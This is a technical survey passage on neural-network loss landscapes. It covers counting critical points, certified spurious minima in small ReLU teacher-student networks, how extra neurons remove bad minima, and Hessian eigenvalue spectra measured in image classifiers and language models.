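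The gradient density ρ_w(0) is hard to control because the gradient of such a loss is not Gaussian. Asgari and colleagues get round this by treating the weighted sums as extra unknowns. For fixed weights and sums, the equations for a critical point are linear in the random inputs, so the enlarged system is Gaussian. This gives an upper bound on the growth rate of the number of local minima whose properties, such as training loss or distance from the true weights, fall in any chosen range.

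A network with ten hidden units and 1,000 inputs has 10,000 weights, so it is overparameterised when trained on 5,000 examples. The theorem's assumptions allow this case, but it counts only points where the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weighted sums are bounded away from zero. Under the squared loss, these derivatives are all zero at an exact fit, so the bound leaves out the zero-error minima. The theorem also requires the hidden units' incoming weights to be bounded away from linear dependence, which rules out duplicated neurons and therefore the plateaus of the previous section. Asgari and colleagues evaluated the bound only for convex losses, as a test and to obtain sharp predictions, and left networks to later work.

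Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, then studied non-convex losses for models with a single weighted sum, so that K = p. They give conditions under which the number of local minima does not grow exponentially, and all the minima that the theorem counts have nearly the same training loss and nearly the same distance from the true weights. They expect only one to remain but do not prove it. If the population loss has a unique minimum, the conditions typically hold once N/K exceeds some constant, whereas earlier general results needed N/K to grow like the logarithm of K.

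Their example is linear regression with the Tukey loss, which rises for small errors and is constant for large ones, so that outliers cannot dominate the fit. At one noise level, their heuristic calculation puts the transition at about five examples per weight (N/K ≈ 5). They ran gradient descent from 30 random starts on the same data, with 200 weights. Above the predicted transition the runs ended at the same minimum, and below it they ended far apart. As N/K fell towards five, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue at the minimum approached zero, so the minimum flattened just before many minima appeared.

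Even then, the theorem rules out minima with a higher training loss only in a large ball around the true weights. Much further out, where the Tukey loss is flat, the calculated rate is positive again, so there may be many more of them there.

These results all concern networks with more examples than weights, the reverse of the condition in Proposition 1. The global minimum in the Tukey example has non-zero loss and is non-degenerate above the transition.

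#### Phase retrieval

In *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026) counted critical points by their number of descending directions. They studied phase retrieval, where a weight vector must be recovered from the squares of N weighted sums, without their signs. Here too, N is larger than K. They fixed the length of the weight vector and sorted critical points by their overlap with the true weights, which is close to zero for a random start.

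They distinguish three classes: all critical points, those whose share of descending directions tends to zero, and the subset of these where the loss does not curve downward towards the true weights, a condition every local minimum must meet. At zero overlap, saddles with few descending directions remain exponentially numerous at every finite N/K, so using their count as a proxy for the number of minima would suggest that minima never disappear. With the extra condition, the minima vanish at about 7.5 examples per weight.

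Even this is too late, because a single negative eigenvalue among thousands does not change the exponential rate of |det H|, so the formula can count a point with one descending direction as a minimum. Maillard and colleagues therefore used random matrix theory to check for an isolated negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector is partly aligned with the true weights.

| Examples per weight | Result at zero overlap |
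|---|---|
| 2.76 | The highest-loss minima acquire a descending direction |
| 4.39 | Even the lowest-loss minima have one |
| 7.49 | The average count of minima falls below one |

They compared these predictions with gradient descent on 512 weights. The runs got stuck at losses inside the predicted band, close to the level where minima are most numerous. The Hessian eigenvalues at those points also matched the prediction closely. At typical minima the main body of eigenvalues starts at zero, so many directions are almost flat, although these non-zero minima need not be strictly degenerate.

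### Stationary points when there are more weights than equations

The Kac-Rice formula breaks down when the minima form a continuous set, because there are infinitely many of them. In the first section's example of fitting a straight line to one data point, the loss is (u + v − t)², where the target t is now random. The determinant of the Hessian is zero everywhere, and the gradient always points along (1, 1) and so has no finite density in the plane, which makes the formula zero times infinity. Asgari and colleagues note that the p − N flat directions described earlier, which exist whenever there are fewer examples than inputs, likewise make the rate in their theorem infinite for every range of properties. Adding a convex penalty on the weights makes the theorem informative again, much as it made the critical points isolated in the deep linear networks of Mehta and colleagues.

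Stationary points with non-zero loss can still be countable. Kent-Dobias (2026) studies a loss that is the sum of N squared random functions of K weights on a sphere. When N is below K, this loss can have zero-error minima, which form a smooth surface. This is the closest random model to the setting of Proposition 1. For cubic functions with targets of zero, his formula implies that stationary points are most numerous at some positive loss when there are more than 0.6 examples per weight, and as the loss approaches zero when there are fewer.

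His solution also shows how flat these low-loss points are. As the loss falls, the density of Hessian eigenvalues at zero grows like one over the square root of the loss, because the error-weighted part of the two-part formula for the Hessian is proportional in size to the square root of the loss. In this model the K − N eigenvalues from that part form a semicircular distribution around zero that narrows as the loss falls, and its height at the centre agrees with his result for the density at zero.

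About half of those K − N eigenvalues are therefore negative. With 1,000 weights and 500 examples, a typical stationary point of very low loss is a saddle with about 250 shallow descending directions. This supports the old saddle argument in the regime that matters here, but only for typical points. Local minima could still exist in smaller numbers, and because the total number of stationary points is exponentially large, even a small share of them may be exponentially many.

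### The shape of random solution sets

Kent-Dobias's 2024 paper extends the counting to the zero-error set itself. The model consists of N random polynomial equations, all with the same target value V₀, in K weights constrained to a sphere. When solutions exist, they form a smooth surface of dimension K − N − 1, where the −1 comes from the sphere constraint.

To study the surface's shape, he picks a random direction, treats position along it as height, and counts the critical points of height on the surface with alternating signs. This count, given by the Kac-Rice formula without the absolute value, is the Euler characteristic. It depends only on the surface's shape, which was a defect before but is what he needs here. Among ordinary closed surfaces, the Euler characteristic is 2 for a sphere and 0 for a doughnut, and it falls by 2 with each further hole. The values of separate pieces add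 up, so a large positive value suggests many pieces, while a large negative value suggests many holes. In odd dimensions it is always zero, so the calculation is informative only in even dimensions.

The solution set of linear equations is either a single sphere or empty. For cubic equations with half as many equations as weights, Kent-Dobias finds four regimes. Each cubic has a standard deviation of about 0.71 at any given point, so the targets in the last two rows are about two standard deviations from the mean.

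| Target value V₀ | Likely shape of the solution set |
|---|---|
| Below 1.099 | Holes outnumber pieces; the outer parts are simple |
| 1.099 to 1.394 | Holes outnumber pieces throughout |
| 1.394 to 1.440 | Many separate pieces |
| Above 1.440 | No solutions |

In this model, Liao and Poggio's picture of many separate zero-error regions fits only a narrow range of targets, just before the equations become unsolvable. A negative Euler characteristic doesn't prove that the set is connected elsewhere, since a surface with many pieces and even more holes also has one. Random cubics also lack a network's symmetries, which affect the number of pieces.

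When there is only one equation, the same calculation describes the level sets of a spin glass. In spin glasses that mix polynomials of different degrees, the level sets break into pieces at an energy that differs from the threshold where minima begin to outnumber saddle points. Gradient descent from a random start also stops above that threshold. Kent-Dobias conjectures that it stops where the level sets break up, but the available simulations are too imprecise to settle this. The statistics of stationary points give no sign of the energy where the break-up happens, which limits what counting them can show.

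Classification replaces the equations with inequalities, so the solution set has edges and corners that his method does not yet handle. The simplest case, the perceptron, does not need this method. A perceptron is a single unit that must give a positive output for some inputs and a negative output for the rest. Each example rules out half of all weight vectors, and the weight vectors that satisfy all N examples, if there are any, form one convex cone, which is connected and has the full K dimensions. For inputs in general position with random labels, Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem implies that the cone always exists up to N = K and exists with probability one half at N = 2K.

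This cone is as flat as a solution set can be, but with random labels it contains on average only a fraction 2⁻ᴺ of all weight vectors, where N is the number of examples. With 1,000 weights and 100 examples, that is about 10⁻³⁰. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, still reaches the cone because that loss is convex.

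## Experiments on small networks whose minima can be checked

A training run that stops at a non-zero loss may have reached a local minimum, a saddle, or a region where the slope is merely tiny, as in the channels described earlier. For small networks, researchers can prove which. Safran and Shamir (2017) did so for thousands of runs in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, and their results directly test the contrast in Proposition 1.

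### A teacher with perpendicular neurons

The teacher is a sum of k ReLUs whose incoming weight vectors are orthonormal, and the student is a sum of n ReLUs. Neither network has biases, and every output weight is fixed at 1. Fixing the output weights removes the rescaling symmetry that makes every critical point of an ordinary ReLU network degenerate, so isolated minima are possible.

Inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the loss is half the expected squared difference between the two networks' outputs. This population loss has an exact formula. For two neurons with weight vectors w and v at an angle θ, the expected product of their outputs is

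‖w‖ ‖v‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π,

and the loss is a sum of such terms. Gradient descent therefore runs without a training set or sampling noise. "Overparameterised" here means that the student is wider than the teacher (n greater than k).

Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for every k up to 20 and every n from k to 20. They used a step size of 0.1 and stopped each run once the gradient for every neuron had length 10⁻⁹ or less. They treated a final loss below 0.001 as a global minimum. No run ended between 0.001 and 0.01, so any cut-off in that range would have classified the runs the same way.

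### Proving that an end point is a minimum

A gradient of 10⁻⁹ doesn't prove that there is a minimum nearby. Safran and Shamir computed three bounds at each remaining end point:

1. an upper bound ε on the length of the gradient;
2. a lower bound λ on the smallest Hessian eigenvalue;
3. an upper bound B on the third derivative in any direction close to the point.

By Taylor's theorem, a short step of length t in any direction changes the loss by at least

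−εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6.

If λ is positive and ε is small enough, this expression is positive for some range of t. The loss is then higher everywhere on a small sphere around the end point than at the end point itself. The lowest point of the enclosed ball must therefore lie inside the sphere, which makes it a local minimum. A further bound on how fast the loss can change shows that the loss cannot fall to zero within so short a distance.

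To exclude rounding errors, they did these calculations in software that guarantees a chosen number of digits. Every certified end point lay within 2 × 10⁻⁶ of a true non-zero local minimum.

The proof works only when λ is positive, so it can certify only non-degenerate minima. In principle it could miss degenerate ones, but few candidates failed the test. Failures occurred at only three network sizes and made up at most 2.4% of the runs at those sizes.

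| Teacher neurons k | Runs ending at non-zero minima, n = k | Smallest Hessian eigenvalue, n = k | Runs ending at non-zero minima, n = k + 1 | Smallest Hessian eigenvalue, n = k + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0.0047 | none | – |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.021 | 0.1% | 0.0059 |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.030 | 0.1% | 0.0057 |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.035 | 0.3% | 0.0054 |
| 15 | 80.3% | 0.038 | 10.1% | 0.0040 |
| 17 | 89.7% | 0.039 | 20.9% | 0.0070 |
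| 19 | 93.4% | 0.038 | 49.1% | 0.0077 |
| 20 | 94.0% | 0.038 | not tested | – |

The eigenvalues are averages over the runs that ended at such minima. With two or more extra neurons, no run ended at a non-zero minimum at any size up to 20.

These minima are common, but their error is small. The average loss at them was 0.033 for k = 20, while the best constant prediction for that teacher has a loss of about 3.4, so a student at such a minimum explains about 99% of the variance in the teacher's outputs.

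### Testing the contrast

The contrast in Proposition 1 is absent when n = k. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, proved that the zero-error minima are then isolated points, one for each way of matching student neurons to teacher neurons, and that every Hessian eigenvalue there is at least 1/4 − 1/(2π), or about 0.091. The non-zero minima in the table are also non-degenerate, but they are flatter in their flattest direction, with smallest eigenvalues between 0.005 and 0.039.

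At larger sizes, curvature hardly distinguishes zero-error minima from non-zero ones. Arjevani and Field's *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models* (2020) derives the Hessian eigenvalues for several families of non-zero minima of this loss. Most of the eigenvalues cluster at small values, and a much smaller number grow in proportion to k. Their follow-up, *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), shows that the eigenvalues at the global minima and at several kinds of non-zero minima agree up to an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of inputs.

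With one extra neuron, the minima show exactly the contrast that Liao and Poggio described. Two student neurons can split one teacher neuron's weight vector v into αv and (1 − α)v, for any α between 0 and 1, so the zero-error minima form line segments joined at their ends. All the non-zero minima that Safran and Shamir found at this width are still isolated and non-degenerate.

The Hessian at the zero-error minima also has more zero eigenvalues than the one-dimensional segments require. If the two neurons that share v move by equal amounts in opposite directions, their combined output doesn't change to first order. This holds for all k input directions, so the Hessian has k zero eigenvalues, but only movement along v keeps the loss at exactly zero. If two equal halves move apart by ε each, at right angles to v, the loss rises by about 0.42ε³, because their combined output changes only for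 inputs close to the corner of the ReLU. Safran and colleagues proved that, as a result, the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of these minima, although it is convex close to the zero-error minima when n = k.

With 19 teacher neurons and 20 student neurons, the network has 380 weights, and the Hessian at its zero-error minima has 19 zero eigenvalues. The Hessian has no zero eigenvalues at the minima with non-zero error that training reached, yet 49.1% of runs ended at one of them. In this setting, training is unreliable even though the zero-error minima are degenerate and the non-zero ones are isolated.

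Adding an extra neuron made the zero-error minima degenerate and greatly reduced failures, from 58.5% to 0.3% for k = 12. But the extra neuron also changes the non-zero minima, which may be the more important effect.

### How the bad minima form

At the non-zero minimum for n = k = 6, five student neurons each lie close to a different one of the teacher's weight vectors. Each has a coefficient of 0.987 on its matching teacher vector and 0.31 on the remaining one. The sixth student neuron has a coefficient of −0.60 on that remaining vector, so it points in roughly the opposite direction.

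Writing the ReLU of x as (|x| + x)/2, as in the work on skip connections, explains this pattern. A neuron with weights −v has the same absolute-value part as one with weights v and differs only in its linear part. If five neurons match the teacher perfectly and the sixth points exactly opposite to the remaining teacher vector, the error is linear in the input and the loss is 0.5. The other neurons can supply most of the missing linear part by tilting slightly towards the unmatched teacher vector. This lowers the loss to 0.025 but also removes the gradient that would turn the sixth neuron around.

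Huang and colleagues found that the non-zero minima fall into families according to the number of such anti-aligned neurons. They replaced the weights with two tables of overlaps, one between student neurons and one between student and teacher neurons. With normally distributed inputs, these overlaps determine the loss and follow their own equations of motion for any number of inputs. Assuming that neurons behave alike within the aligned group and within the anti-aligned group reduces the conditions for a critical point when n = k to 11 equations.

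Each solution has a predicted loss, and the losses from 10,000 simulated runs clustered at these values. The next table shows the share of runs that ended in each family for a teacher with 17 neurons.

| Anti-aligned neurons | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero error) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
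| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

About 19% of the runs with 18 student neurons ended outside these families, some probably in families with five or six anti-aligned neurons.

The counts are less certain for wider students. Elsewhere in the same paper, between 57.5% and 64.2% of runs reach zero error when the student has one extra neuron. With two extra neurons, a comparison of training methods gives only 77.5% for ordinary gradient descent, against 99.63% in the table. Huang and colleagues say their results closely match those of Safran and Shamir. The match is good for equal widths, but with 17 teacher neurons and one extra student neuron, they report 36.9% of runs at non-zero minima, against Safran and Shamir's 20.9%.

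### What an extra neuron changes

Safran and colleagues explain part of the improvement by neuron splitting. The output weights are fixed here, so a neuron with weights w becomes two neurons with weights αw and (1 − α)w. Moving the copies apart by u and −u then gives the loss a curvature of

uᵀCu / (α(1 − α)).

C is the part of that neuron's Hessian block that comes from inputs at its corner, where w·x = 0. The rest of the block contributes nothing, because the copies' movements cancel. If C has a negative eigenvalue, every split with α strictly between 0 and 1 turns the minimum into a strict saddle.

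They proved that at any non-zero minimum with n ≤ k, at least one neuron has a C with a negative eigenvalue, provided that the lengths of the student's weight vectors add up to at most k. They have not proved that every minimum meets this condition, so they tested it. For each k from 6 to 100, they ran gradient descent from 500 ordinary starts and from 100 starts with very large weights. Every minimum they reached met the condition. At the non-zero minima, every neuron had a C with a negative eigenvalue.

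With finite training sets and one output, by contrast, copied ReLU units stayed at local minima as long as no example lay at an active unit's corner. The two results are compatible, because normally distributed inputs always include some arbitrarily close to the corner, while with a finite training set the copies can move apart a little before any example crosses a corner. This distance shrinks as the number of examples grows, so for a large training set the flat region around the copied minimum may be too small to stop gradient descent.

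The splitting argument covers only minima inherited from narrower students. Huang and colleagues found that the minima trapping students with one extra neuron cannot arise by splitting a neuron or adding an idle one, and that they have at least two anti-aligned neurons in addition to the extra one. With a single anti-aligned neuron, the researchers found no stable solution for 17 teacher neurons.

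That can't be a rule for all sizes. The one non-zero minimum that Safran and Shamir certified for k = 8 and n = 9 has seven neurons close to seven teacher vectors, and two that point away from the eighth. One of those two is the extra neuron, so the minimum belongs to the family that vanishes at 17.

To test stability, Huang and colleagues took non-zero minima of the student with n = k, added an idle neuron and disturbed all the weights with random noise. Without the extra neuron the weights returned to the minimum, but with it they moved away even after small disturbances.

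Their variations on the experiment show which features of the set-up matter:

- **Output weights.** Training these as well changes little. Zero error then follows in 13.2%, 67.9% and 99.5% of runs with zero, one and two extra neurons.
- **Number of inputs.** With between 196 and 784 inputs and random teachers, the loss levels blur but remain recognisable.
- **Activation.** A leaky ReLU also produces anti-aligned neurons. An S-shaped activation has local minima without them, which fits the explanation above, since such a function has no absolute-value part.
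- **Length of the weight vectors.** If every student neuron must keep length 1, a student with two extra neurons never gets below a loss of about 0.355. The surplus neurons cannot shrink to zero, and their output remains as error.

The last variation shows that extra neurons help partly because they can become idle, which also creates the flat directions at zero error.

### Teachers for which extra width is not enough

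Perpendicular teacher neurons may be an easy case. The three-neuron teacher of Zimmermann and colleagues is harder, as its loss keeps a non-zero minimum at every student width. They proved a result that helps to explain why extra neurons have so little effect there. For any teacher with two inputs, at any critical point where all the student's output weights are positive, the student's neurons point in at most twice as many directions as the teacher has neurons. A student with 1,000 neurons that reaches such a point for the three-neuron teacher uses at most six directions, and all its other neurons duplicate those directions.

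A second example comes from *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks* (2026), which classifies every critical point for networks with a cubic activation, s³, and a target that is a straight line. For the target x on the interval from 0 to 1, the networks at the non-global minima compute

1/2 + (28/5)(x − 1/2)³.

The expected squared error is 1/75, or 16% of the target's variance. Three or more cubic neurons can fit the line exactly, because (x + 1)³ + (x − 1)³ − 2x³ = 6x.

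The earlier classification of duplicated neurons predicts when these minima remain minima in wider networks. Separating two copies that both have positive shares lowers the loss, so at a minimum one copy must have a positive share and all the others negative shares. A direct calculation confirms that such points are local minima at any width. They form continuous sets, so they are degenerate, unlike the isolated non-zero minima in Safran and Shamir's experiment.

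### Finite training sets

All these experiments use the population loss, so they don't test Proposition 1 in its original sense, with more weights than examples. The certified minima do carry over to real training sets, because the sphere argument only requires the loss to be higher on the sphere than at its centre, and this also holds for the average loss over enough random examples. But those training sets would have far more examples than the student has weights.

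In *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape* (2018), Mario Geiger and colleagues studied what happens as the number of weights increases relative to the data. They compared training to packing elliptical particles into a box. At low density the particles can avoid overlapping, so the energy is zero. Above a critical density some overlaps are unavoidable and the packing jams. Similarly, their fully connected networks could fit the data only above a fairly definite size. Near that size, the Hessian at the end points of training was close to instability.

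The two-part Hessian formula suggests why stuck networks should disappear as K grows. For a network with one output, the part made from products of gradients has rank at most N, so it can offset at most N negative eigenvalues of the error-weighted part. At a local minimum it has to offset all of them. If about half of the error-weighted part's K eigenvalues are negative, as happens at typical low-loss points in Kent-Dobias's random model when K is much larger than N, then non-zero minima can exist only when K is at most about 2N.

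Liao and Poggio's CIFAR-10 network has more than twice as many weights as training images, so by this count it would have no non-zero minima if it had one output. But it has ten outputs, which makes the bound on the rank larger than the number of weights, so the argument doesn't rule out non-zero minima.

The assumption about negative eigenvalues fails for some networks. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output, the error-weighted part is zero at every critical point where all the output weights are non-zero and no example lies at a corner. The argument therefore doesn't apply to those networks, and Christof and Kowalczyk later proved that they have non-zero local minima for almost any data.

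#### Counting the minima of small networks

Some researchers have tried to list every minimum of a small network's training loss. David Wales and others did this with methods that chemists had developed for finding the stable shapes of molecules, which are the local minima of an energy function. They also search for transition states, which are saddles with exactly one descending direction, because the lowest path between two neighbouring minima passes through one. *Physics-Inspired Interpretability Of Machine Learning Models*, a 2023 paper in the same tradition, describes how to draw the minima and transition states as a tree called a disconnectivity graph. Each branch ends at the loss of one minimum, and two branches join at the loss that any path between their minima must reach.

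*The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* (2018) applied this to networks that learn whether two binary inputs differ. The number of minima grew rapidly with the number of hidden units and fell as the penalty on large weights became stronger. In *Archetypal landscapes for deep neural networks*, Verpoort, Lee and Wales (2020) found more minima when data were scarce and networks deeper, but these minima had similar losses and low barriers between them, which agrees with the idea that larger networks are easier to train. These counts are weak evidence about degeneracy, because a penalty on the weights can isolate minima that would otherwise form continuous sets, as it did in the deep linear networks of Mehta and colleagues.

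A newer method uses algebra instead of a search. *Algebraic Approach to Ridge-Regularized Mean Squared Error Minimization* (2025) studies a ReLU network with one input, two hidden units and five training examples, and adds a penalty on squared weights. Each unit is either active or inactive on each example, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. Within each pattern the loss is a polynomial, so a computer can solve for its minima exactly.

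The paper's data set gave one curve of minima and eight isolated minima. The curve shows that a penalty does not always remove continuous sets of minima. The isolated minima lie on boundaries between patterns, where some example is exactly at a unit's corner. The loss has no Hessian there, so the definition of degeneracy does not apply to them. Liao and Poggio's smooth polynomial networks have no minima of this type.

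#### Poor minima from chosen starting points

Finding every minimum is impossible for networks of practical size, but finding a single poor one can be easy. Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu constructed small data sets whose training loss has local minima far above the lowest loss (*Local minima in training of neural networks*, 2016). Micah Goldblum and colleagues found poor minima in a range of classifiers by choosing the starting weights instead of the data (*Truth or Backpropaganda?*, 2019).

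Their construction makes every neuron active on every training example, for instance through large positive biases, so that the best linear classifier becomes a local minimum of the whole network's loss. Christof and Kowalczyk turned this mechanism into a general theorem in 2022. Because these minima are flat, Goldblum's experiments show that large classifiers have non-zero minima of the kind Proposition 1 excludes. Ordinary random starts rarely lead to them, but the experiments do not measure how often they do.

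#### Searches that stop at points that are not critical

Other researchers looked for critical points of all kinds, including saddles, by minimising the squared length of the gradient. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) showed in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* that these searches often end at points that are not critical, because the squared length can have local minima where the gradient is not zero.

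The function x³ + x shows how this happens. Its slope, 3x² + 1, is never below 1, so it has no critical points. But the square of the slope is smallest at x = 0, and a search that minimises it stops there. The same thing happens in a network wherever the gradient is non-zero but the Hessian multiplied by the gradient gives zero. Frye and colleagues call these regions gradient-flat, and found that searches on network losses often converge to or pass through them.

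Such points are more likely when the Hessian has many zero eigenvalues, as in the overparameterised networks of Proposition 1. Frye and colleagues therefore advise caution about earlier reports of critical points in network losses. The measurements by Dauphin and colleagues, which linked higher error to more descending directions, are among the results that depend on how accurately the search converged. Safran and Shamir's certificates do not have this weakness, because they bound the gradient relative to the curvature at each point, but they work only where the smallest eigenvalue is positive.

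## Measurements on trained full-size networks

Safran and Shamir could certify their minima because their networks had at most 400 weights. For networks hundreds or millions of times larger, researchers have to infer the landscape from how training behaves and from estimates of the curvature where training ends.

### Liao and Poggio's CIFAR-10 experiments

Liao and Poggio trained a six-layer network (counting the input) on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. Some runs used SGD with batches of 100 images and others used full-batch gradient descent. Without sampling noise, a full-batch run should settle in any local minimum whose basin it enters, unless the minimum is too steep for the step size. With enough time and small enough steps, every run still reached zero classification error and negligible loss. SGD paths looked much the same when the labels were random.

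Nothing stopped these runs along their paths, but they are weak evidence about the rest of the landscape. With a failure rate of 26%, ten independent runs would still all succeed one time in twenty, and Liao and Poggio's full-batch runs were not independent, because they branched off a single main run. Successful runs also cannot rule out minima that random starts rarely reach, such as the flat ones that Goldblum and colleagues found in large classifiers by choosing the starting weights.

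Liao and Poggio also tested how flat the loss surface was where training ended. They trained a network for 60 passes through the data with SGD and 400 with full-batch gradient descent. They then added random noise to every layer, with a standard deviation one tenth of that of the layer's weights, and retrained for 200 more full-batch passes. Four repetitions ended at four different sets of weights. With smaller noise, about 1% of the average weight, the network made no training errors immediately after the noise was added or during retraining, and the four runs still ended at different weights.

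Degenerate minima would produce this result, but so would minima with small positive curvature. Random noise spreads evenly over all directions, so if ten of the 188,810 were steep, they would receive on average 0.005% of the noise's squared length. Retraining undoes the displacement along steep directions and hardly changes the rest, whether the curvature there is zero or only tiny. The absence of mistakes is also weak evidence for degeneracy, since any network that classifies with a margin tolerates small changes. Under cross-entropy, the runs also had no zero-loss minimum to reach.

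In their last test, interpolation, they averaged the weights of the main run with those of a perturbed branch after each training pass. The averaged network had about the same error as the two original networks, and sometimes slightly less, when the branch had split off late or after little noise, but it did worse than both when the branch had split off early or after heavy noise.

Based on this, they pictured the landscape as a collection of basins, each with a flat global minimum at the bottom. They also described a fractal variant with walls inside the basins at every level of error, and conceded that such a simple model was unlikely to describe the true surface completely.

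### Hessian spectra of small classifiers

The Hessian's eigenvalues give a more direct test of degeneracy. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Sagun and Bottou, 2016) computed them for small networks and found a bulk concentrated around zero and a few large eigenvalues separate from it. Enlarging the network sharpened the concentration around zero but left the large eigenvalues unchanged.

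Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, explained the two groups of eigenvalues with the two-part Hessian formula. They argued that the error-weighted part becomes negligible late in training, leaving only the gradient products. If examples within a class are similar, their gradients are too, so the number of large eigenvalues should be close to the number of classes.

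The test used artificial data with 2 to 50 classes and networks with two hidden layers of 30 units. The next table shows the resulting counts for ReLU networks trained by gradient descent.

| Classes | Weights | Large eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,022 | 2 |
| 5 | 4,115 | 5 |
| 10 | 4,270 | 10 |
| 20 | 4,580 | 21 |
| 50 | 5,510 | 49 |

The match depends on the cutoff for large eigenvalues. These counts use a threshold of 0.003, which the researchers chose by looking for a bend in the plotted eigenvalues. Placing the cutoff at the widest gap between eigenvalues instead gives 4 large eigenvalues for 20 classes. For tanh networks no such threshold was available, and the widest gap gave 2 for both 5 and 10 classes.

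Some eigenvalues of the Hessian were still negative long after the loss had stopped falling noticeably. They were much smaller in magnitude than the large positive ones, and their share of the total did not change with network width. These runs had therefore not reached a local minimum, so Proposition 1, which compares only minima, does not apply to them.

According to *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (2019), the large eigenvalues come from the gradient products, while most of the bulk's energy (the sum of its squared eigenvalues) comes from the error-weighted part. A bulk that comes from the error-weighted part indicates that errors remain, and it should narrow towards zero as they disappear.

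*The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) objected that these studies used networks with only thousands of weights, while networks in practical use had tens of millions or more, and that nobody knew whether the pattern would hold at that size.

### Spectra of language models

The Hessian of a network with 168 million weights has about 28 million billion entries, too many to store. A computer can still multiply it by a vector, for example by computing the gradient at two points slightly apart along that vector and dividing the difference between the gradients by the distance between the points. The Lanczos method repeats such multiplications, starting from a random vector. After m steps it returns m eigenvalues, each representing a group of neighbouring ones.

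The largest model measured this way is OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) ran ten Lanczos steps on it using short Wikipedia passages. They found extremely large negative eigenvalues and interpret these as evidence that the model had not memorised the text, but they call the result only indicative because they do not know what OpenAI trained the model on. The ten values this method gives are too few to determine how many of the 120 billion eigenvalues are near zero.

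The method is also sensitive to how far the two gradient points are displaced. On a model with 160 million weights, the large eigenvalues stood out only for displacements between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) examined a smaller model in much more detail. They trained a language model with 168 million weights on 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and ran 1,200 Lanczos steps on saved copies of it. Storing the intermediate vectors took about 750 gigabytes, spread over 16 graphics processors. As a rule of thumb, *n* Lanczos steps can resolve eigenvalues down to 1/*n*² of the largest, which here is about 1/1.4 million.

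For small and medium batch sizes, the Hessian had about as many large eigenvalues as there were tokens in the model's vocabulary (8,192). This corresponds to one large eigenvalue per class in a classifier, since a language model chooses among tokens as a classifier chooses among classes. The remaining eigenvalues followed a power law, with the i-th largest proportional to i to the power −α. α was about 0.96 for the part of the Hessian built from gradient products and about 0.65 for the full Hessian. The shape of this tail did not depend on the batch size, and for the gradient-product part it was the same from the 100,000th eigenvalue to the ten-millionth.

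With an exponent of 0.96, eigenvalue number ten million is about 83 times smaller than number 100,000, but it isn't zero. There is also no sudden drop where the constrained directions end. A smooth zero-error minimum would have bN positive eigenvalues followed by exact zeros. The tail that Meterez and colleagues compared covers only about 6% of the model's eigenvalues, and many of the rest may lie below the method's resolution.

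#### Small eigenvalues and zero eigenvalues

The difference between a small eigenvalue and a zero one may not matter for training. If the curvature in some direction is 10⁻⁶ and the step size is 0.1, gradient descent needs about ten million steps to cover 63% of the distance to the minimum along that direction. Moving about 141 units from the minimum would raise the loss by only 0.01, so the direction is flat in practice.

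The difference between tiny and zero eigenvalues matters mathematically because a continuous set of minima requires exact zeros. A numerical spectrum cannot establish exact zeros, since rounding errors and finite resolution blur everything below some threshold. Many tiny eigenvalues can also add up in the total curvature, which determines how much the loss rises on average when random noise is added to the weights. When the kth largest eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k (α = 1), the eigenvalues ranked from one million to ten million contribute as much to this total as those ranked from 100,000 to one million.

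Exact zeros can instead come from a symmetry. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain attention heads. Each head multiplies its input by a value matrix, mixes the results across positions in a text and then multiplies by an output matrix. Multiplying one of these matrices by any invertible matrix, and the other by its inverse, leaves the head's function unchanged.

The model of Meterez and colleagues has 12 layers of 16 heads, and each head works in 1,024/16 = 64 dimensions. If the value and output matrices have full rank, the symmetry gives 64² = 4,096 flat directions per head and 786,432 in total, about 0.5% of the weights. These directions exist at any loss, as with the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks, so every critical point where the matrices have full rank is degenerate.

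### Paths of low loss between solutions

If zero-error minima form one connected set, a path should lead from any solution to any other without the loss rising. The simplest test is to evaluate the loss along the straight line between two trained networks, but the loss can rise on that line just because their hidden units are ordered differently. For example, swapping the units in a network with two hidden units doesn't change the function it computes. But halfway between the original and the swapped copy, both units have the same incoming weights, so the network there can compute only what a one-unit network can. A network with two hidden layers of 30 units each has about 7 × 10⁶⁴ such reorderings.

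Sagun and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with batches of 1,000 for 25,000 steps, then continued the same run with batches of 32 for 25,000 more. When the batch size changed, the loss jumped before falling again. The second end point was about 1% more accurate than the first, and many researchers at the time would have assigned the two to different basins. The loss along the straight line between them had no barrier. They concluded that large and small batches had reached the same basin, though a single continued run doesn't show whether separately trained networks would do the same.

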